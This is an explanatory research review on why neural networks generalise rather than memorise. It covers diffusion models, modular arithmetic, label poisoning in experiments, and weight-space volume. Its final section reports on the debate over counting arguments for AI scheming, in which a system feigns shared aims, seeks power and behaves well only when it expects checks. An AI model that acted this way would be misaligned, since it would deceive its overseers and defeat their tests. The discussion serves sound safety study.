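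Generated images have *novelty* if they are not copies of training images, and *fidelity* if they match the true distribution. A generator that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity. The slow growth of memorisation explains why generated images are novel, but not why they match the true distribution.

Their evidence comes from U-Nets trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures, with between 3 million and 201 million weights:

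| Change | Start of memorising | Best fidelity before memorising |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network | Earlier | Better |
| Larger batches | Fewer steps, same number of passes through the data | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Later than proportional scaling predicts | Better |

The first two rows are hard to explain by the ratio of capacity to data alone. Adding images lowers that ratio and enlarging the network raises it, yet both improve fidelity. The crossover of Buchanan and colleagues may correctly predict when a small model starts to copy, but it cannot explain why larger networks generate better images before they start copying.

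The effect of the learning rate does not fully match existing theory either. Gradient descent with large steps cannot settle in a very narrow minimum of the loss, because each step overshoots it. The memorising optimum is typically narrow, so a high enough learning rate should keep training from ending there. But this argument concerns the end of training, and Marion and Wu saw fidelity improve much earlier.

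They had also expected fidelity to improve steadily until memorising began, but it improved, worsened and then improved again, whether they compared the generated images with the training set or the test set. They checked whether the network was learning different noise levels at different times, but found no pattern that explained the result. Similar experiments on ImageNet did not show the effect.

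Comparing scores on the training and test sets did not reveal copying either, because both sets come from the same distribution and a network that copies its training pictures also scores well against the test pictures. Marion and Wu therefore took memorising to start when the test loss separated from the training loss. The kernel model shows that this separation can happen before any copying, so their times are not directly comparable with times based on counting copies.

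Large training sets do not prevent all copying. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which the large image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images, and Buchanan and colleagues list duplicated images among the known causes. An image that appears 100 times contributes 100/n of the loss instead of 1/n, so by the argument about gradients, a network should memorise it about 100 times as fast, possibly within an ordinary training run.

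## Whether the preference comes from gradient descent

At p = 113, a network of width 56 can memorise 6,328 random labels. When Song and Ye trained ten networks of this width on the same number of division problems, at least one learned to divide without memorising first. It is natural to infer that gradient descent prefers the rule. Written out, the inference has four steps:

1. At this size, some weights memorise the training answers.
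2. Those weights satisfy the training objective as well as weights that use the rule.
3. Training does not take them.
4. So gradient descent has an implicit bias against memorising.

Song and Ye only suggest that gradient descent may not favour memorising, even in a network with room for it. The first and third steps hold up fairly well for some network sizes, but the second is doubtful for these networks. The fourth does not follow from the others, because the architecture or the starting weights could produce the same preference.

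### Do memorising weights exist?

The first step relies on a capacity estimate extrapolated from smaller networks. The random-label runs at width 56 avoid that extrapolation, since those networks fit 6,328 labels. But their inputs were random strings, so the runs don't prove that the same network could store each division answer separately.

*Poisoning* would test this more directly. The experimenter adds examples with wrong labels to the training set and trains until the network fits everything. The resulting weights get the original examples right and the added ones wrong, so they fit the original training set without following the rule. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) produced such weights for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. For division, one could add the held-out half of the table with wrong answers. The network might then have to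 store twice as many bits, so the test would suit only networks well above P_mem.

The third step is evidence of a preference only if training could have reached the memorising weights. This rules out networks smaller than about twice P_mem, so the best evidence comes from the much larger networks that generalise immediately at larger primes.

### What the objective rewards

Song and Ye's standard settings include strong weight decay and dropout, and both may favour the rule over memorising. Under this weight decay, a weight with no gradient halves in about 693 updates, or 53 epochs at p = 113. The circuit-efficiency account is that memorising needs larger weights than the rule. If so, weight decay penalises memorising more. That would be an explicit bias, because the experimenters chose to penalise large weights.

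With dropout, an answer that depends on only a few signals will often be lost, so the network has to store it with some redundancy. A rule that all the examples share may be easier to store redundantly, but nobody has measured the difference here. Song and Ye kept dropout at 0.2 in every comparison of the crossing with the onset, so dropout's contribution is unknown.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. In the runs without it, at least two of six primes still had an identifiable onset, which by definition means that some smaller network had a run that generalised without a delay. But these runs still used dropout, and networks trained without weight decay may have a different capacity. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues is cleaner evidence that a preference can persist without these techniques, because it generalised well without weight decay or altered copies of the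 pictures.

"Gradient descent" also covers many procedures, and their settings affect how quickly a network memorises. Song and Ye trained networks on random labels at three learning rates, with two seeds each:

| Learning rate | Epochs to memorise, width 64 | Epochs to memorise, width 216 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,507 | 120.5 |
| 0.0003 | 558 | 42 |
| 0.001 (standard) | 814 | 17 |

The standard learning rate was the fastest for the wide network but not for the narrow one. If the order in which the two solutions appear depends on their relative speed, part of the apparent preference may come from the learning rate used.

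Because of an error in the code, the networks received no effective information about the symbols' positions. They could tell 4/6 from 6/4 only because each symbol can draw on earlier symbols but not on later ones. A network with working position information might memorise or generalise at a different speed, but Song and Ye did not test one.

### Starting from memorised random labels

Liu and colleagues tested how much the starting weights matter by changing only those weights and keeping the algorithm and training set the same. They produced the new starting weights by first training on random labels. For this stage, they made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They used ResNet18 and three other image networks, and CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets.

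When plain SGD then trained the networks on the true labels, most still reached 100% training accuracy, about as quickly as from a random start. But test accuracy was lower, by up to 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Using more randomly labelled copies lowered test accuracy further, at first quickly and then more slowly.

The researchers then tried every combination of three common training devices: altered copies of the correctly labelled pictures, weight decay, and momentum, which adds a share of the previous update to each new one. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average test accuracies were:

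| Devices used with the true labels | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Altered copies | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Altered copies and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Altered copies and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each device removed most of the damage by itself, and any two removed nearly all of it. Liu and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought. The momentum result fits this conclusion less well, because momentum removed almost all the damage by itself without adding a penalty or changing the training images. With a momentum setting of 0.9, repeated updates in the same direction build up to ten times their normal size, so larger effective steps may have moved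 the network away from its bad start.

Plain SGD seems to have done so badly because it changed the bad solution just enough to fit the true labels. Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved by dividing the distance between the starting and final weights by the norm of the final weights. ResNet18 moved about 0.95 when it learned the true labels from a random start, but only 0.21 when it started from the random-label weights.

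With all three devices, the figure was 12.4. Much of that distance comes from the weights shrinking rather than from the solution being far away. The distance between two points is at most the sum of their norms, so a ratio of 12.4 requires starting weights with a norm at least 11.4 times that of the final ones.

SGD can also get completely stuck at a bad solution. With a squared-error loss, every example has zero error at a perfect fit, so every batch has a zero gradient and the weights stop moving. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied what happens if the algorithm adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. The errors then never vanish, and the weights keep moving. Under some smoothness conditions, this version of SGD comes close to a point where the gradient of

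L + (ησ²/B) × R

is nearly zero, even if it starts at a perfect fit. L is the ordinary training loss, η the learning rate, σ the strength of the noise and B the batch size. R penalises curvature. For a small learning rate, it is a quarter of the total curvature of the loss, so the weights drift towards flatter solutions. Doubling the batch size halves the strength of this effect. The penalty is an implicit bias in the strict sense, because it appears nowhere in the objective.

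Updates, noise and starting weights therefore together determine which solution training selects. Song and Ye compared the starting weights of ten networks trained on modular division with the frequencies that dominated after training. In eight of the ten, those frequencies already had an above-average share at the start, and their average advantage was about 6%. So chance differences in the starting weights seem to influence which version of the rule a network learns. Whether they also affect the choice between the rule and memorising is a separate question.

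### Fitting without gradient descent

Suppose we replaced gradient descent with random guessing, drawing all the weights at random until the network fits the training set. If the resulting network usually generalises, the preference does not depend on gradient descent. The *volume hypothesis*, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts this outcome. It holds that among the weights that fit the training set, those that generalise occupy much more volume than those that don't, where "volume" means the probability of drawing such weights from a chosen distribution.

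As an invented example, suppose one in 10¹⁰ random weight settings implements the general rule and one in 10¹² fits the training set in some other way. Guessing settings at random until one fits the data would then find the general rule about 99% of the time.

The hypothesis also gives a reason to expect generalisation. If a random setting has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of implementing the rule, guessing takes about 10 billion tries on average to find it. A setting that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs gets 300 random training examples right with a probability of 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even if all 10 billion settings were like this, the chance that any would fit all the examples would be only about 0.02%. So guessing generalises well if the architecture makes the rule common enough and there are enough examples to eliminate the alternatives. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and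 Berchenko, 2026) traces this reasoning to earlier work on networks' bias towards simple functions.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether guessing works well. Chiang and colleagues found that it generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in 2024 with different starting distributions and loss scaling, and found that guessing did worse, especially in wide networks.

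### Wide networks and deep networks

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved results in both directions for a simplified kind of network in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* The network must reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. It represents the table as a product of weight matrices, sometimes with a non-linear function applied between them. The true table is simple, meaning it has low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, every row is a multiple of a single row.

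For example, suppose we know three entries of a two-by-two table. The first row is 1, 2 and the second begins with 3. If the table has rank one, the second row is three times the first, so the missing entry must be 6. Without that restriction, it could be any number.

In a very wide network with random weights, the entries of the product behave almost like independent random numbers, so knowing three of them gives practically no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that as the width grows, guessing becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. For normally distributed weights, any remaining advantage shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent with small starting weights recovers the table in a two-layer version of this problem. Good generalisation therefore does depend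 on gradient descent in that case.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so almost every guess is a simple table, and those that fit the measurements are likely to be close to the true one. For a linear network and a true table of rank one, the chance that a fitting guess generalises poorly falls at least as fast as one over the depth. This theorem assumes that the random weights are rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size.

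Alexander and colleagues also tested both effects on five-by-five tables, using 15 measurements. Guessing did worse in wider networks and better in deeper ones. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with one of the two non-linear functions they tried.

The theorem about width keeps fixed how closely a guess must fit the measurements while the width grows, so it does not rule out that guessing would generalise at every width if the fit had to be close enough. The researchers ruled this out only under much stronger assumptions. The theorems also do not cover transformers that learn arithmetic.

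### More training data

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the experiments against the volume hypothesis had used at most 32 training examples, while others that supported it had used far more, so they measured volumes for sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so volume here means the number of weight settings.

Blind guessing would take far too long with 600 images, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which walks through the settings by reversing a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of training and test accuracy is. If a proposed move leads to a combination that seems 100 times as common as the current one, the algorithm accepts it only 1% of the time. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination within the range under study. Each visit to a combination raises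 its estimate. When the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates have settled. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives test accuracy for the smallest network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). "Typical fit" is the most common test accuracy among settings that get every training image right.

| Training images | Digits, typical fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
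|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's advantage fell from 30 to 13.5 points on digits and from 27 to 9 points on clothing. The other networks mostly followed the same pattern, but for a deeper one the advantage on digits rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows.

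The gap in accuracy shrinks with more training data, but the ratio of errors doesn't always. On digits, a typical fit makes 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent was better in every comparison, so these experiments don't show that its advantage would disappear with enough data. But much of the ability to generalise is available without gradient descent, since a typical fit to 600 digit images gets 75% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

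Widening the networks improved the typical fit in nearly every case here, but it made guessing worse in the matrix problem. The effect of width on volume evidently depends on the architecture and the task.

### How large are the solutions?

Fan and colleagues measured the volume around individual solutions of ordinary networks. They moved away from the trained weights in 500 random directions and recorded the distance at which the training loss exceeded a threshold. In a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of the nth power of this distance. If one solution extends 1% further in every direction than another and the network has 100,000 weights, its volume is about 10⁴³² times as large. Because of this sensitivity, a single unusually long direction can dominate the estimate. The method also misses any part of the region that a straight line from the trained weights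 cannot reach without crossing the loss threshold.

Poisoned solutions had smaller volumes than ordinary ones, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs with little poisoning. This held even when the wrong labels equalled only about 3% of the original training set. The result supports the volume hypothesis, since the solutions that generalise worst are also hard to find by chance.

Solutions that generalise very well can also have small volumes. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images reached 97.7% test accuracy, while one trained on only 60 reached 67.5%. Both fit the 60 images, but the better network had the smaller volume when volume was measured on those images alone. A bias towards large volumes could explain why training on 60 images finds neither the worst solutions nor the best. Adding data shrinks the volumes of mediocre solutions faster than those of better ones, until the better ones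 are relatively large.

The most relevant measurement comes from Fan and colleagues, who trained a network with one hidden layer on arithmetic modulo 97 until it grokked. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose sharply and the volume around the weights fell. The general solution therefore had a smaller volume around it than the memorising solution that came before.

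The finding is evidence against the simple idea that a network groks by wandering until it enters a large, flat region. The steady decrease in volume looks more like gradual progress towards the rule. The finding does not refute the volume hypothesis, which concerns the total volume of all the general solutions, because many small solutions could together fill more space than a few large ones.

### Rarity and training time

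Song and Ye used volume differently, to calculate how long training would take to find memorising weights. It might take a very long time if those weights fill only a tiny part of weight space.

Any fixed setting of the weights gets one random label right with probability 1/V, where V is the number of possible labels, and n random labels right with probability 1/Vⁿ. So on average, a fraction 1/Vⁿ of weight space fits the labels, whatever the number of parameters.

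In a network with 100,000 parameters whose training labels take up 27.5% of its estimated capacity, the labels hold 0.275 × 0.785 × 100,000, or about 21,600 bits, so the share is about 2⁻²¹⁶⁰⁰. If training time grew in direct proportion to rarity, it would include a factor of about 10⁶⁵⁰⁰. The fitted law for memorisation time instead has a factor of e^(15.47 × 0.275), or about 70. With the law's constant of 2.94 epochs, memorising takes about 210 epochs.

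The two exponents, about 15,000 and about 4, are too far apart for measurement error to explain. Gradient descent evidently does not search by trial and error, because the gradient gives it a direction at every step. Rarity alone is therefore a poor reason to expect training to miss a memorising solution. Song and Ye point out that other theories in which training has to cross barriers remain possible, provided the height of the barrier does not equal this count.

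The calculation does not rule out the volume hypothesis, because that hypothesis compares two volumes and makes no prediction about time. For division at p = 113, random weights should memorise the 6,328 training answers with a probability of roughly 2⁻⁴³³⁰⁰, if true answers are as hard to match by chance as random ones. The rule occupies more of weight space than memorisation does if random weights implement it with a higher probability. In a network with P_mem parameters, specifying the rule would have to take fewer than 0.785 bits per weight on average. That seems possible for a short rule, but nobody has measured it for these transformers.

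### A dispute about counting

Some arguments about AI risk also infer what training will find from the number of possible solutions. In a report on *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for other ends, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting it. According to this argument, many different goals could lead a system to scheme, whereas a system that does not scheme must have benign motives. Schemers therefore seem to outnumber non-schemers, and training seems more likely to produce a schemer. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

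Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning gives a false prediction about ordinary networks. Far more functions fit a training set and fail on new examples than fit it and generalise, so counting them would lead us to expect overfitting. Yet trained networks often generalise well. In their view, because the argument fails here, it cannot support a prediction of scheming.

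In modular division with p = 113, a network could complete the held-out half of the table in 115⁶³²⁸ ways, or about 10¹³⁰⁴⁰, and only one of them is correct. If all of them were equally likely, no network would ever learn to divide, yet Song and Ye's networks routinely did.

Critics replied that functions are the wrong thing to count, because some functions can be produced by far more settings of the weights than others. A count over weight settings, or over programs of different lengths, might correctly favour generalisation and still favour scheming. Defenders of the essay answered that nobody has shown that more weight settings correspond to schemers, and that this empirical claim could easily be false. One critic who preferred to count over weight settings agreed that researchers do not yet understand weight space well enough to do so effectively.

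The volume experiments support part of each position. They count over weights, which gives very different results from counting over functions. Typical weights that fit 600 digit images in the smallest network of Pakman and colleagues have 75% test accuracy, while a typical function that fits the same images would have only about 10%. So Belrose and Pope have not refuted every counting argument by showing that one version predicts overfitting. But a correct count over weights can still wrongly predict what training finds. In the wide matrix networks of Alexander and colleagues, almost all the weights that fit the data generalise badly, yet gradient descent finds ones that generalise well. Predicting scheming from a count would require evidence that training follows the count in that case.

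Another reply was that networks avoid overfitting because engineers spent years finding techniques that prevent it, and that no techniques against scheming are as well tested. The evidence on this is mixed. The Inception network generalised without the usual explicit techniques, so they are not always necessary. However, architectures, starting weights and learning rates are also products of long experience, and bad starting weights lowered ResNet18's test accuracy by almost 29 points when it trained without those explicit techniques.

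Some critics accepted much of the objection, agreeing that a strict counting argument, which treats all goals as equally likely, is very weak. But they pointed out that Carlsmith's report also contains arguments that take the path of training into account. In one of these, a system acquires an unintended goal early, before it has any reason to scheme, and later behaves well in training to protect that goal. Counting solutions neither supports nor refutes this possibility. The experiments on networks first trained on random labels show that early training can affect the final solution, but they covered only image classification, and the effect largely disappeared with momentum or weight decay.

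Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. A network that has only memorised its training set gets held-out examples wrong, so researchers can detect the problem by testing it on those examples. A successful schemer would pass such a test, because it would behave well whenever it expected its developers to be checking. Good test accuracy is therefore evidence against overfitting, but it cannot show by itself that training tends to avoid schemers.
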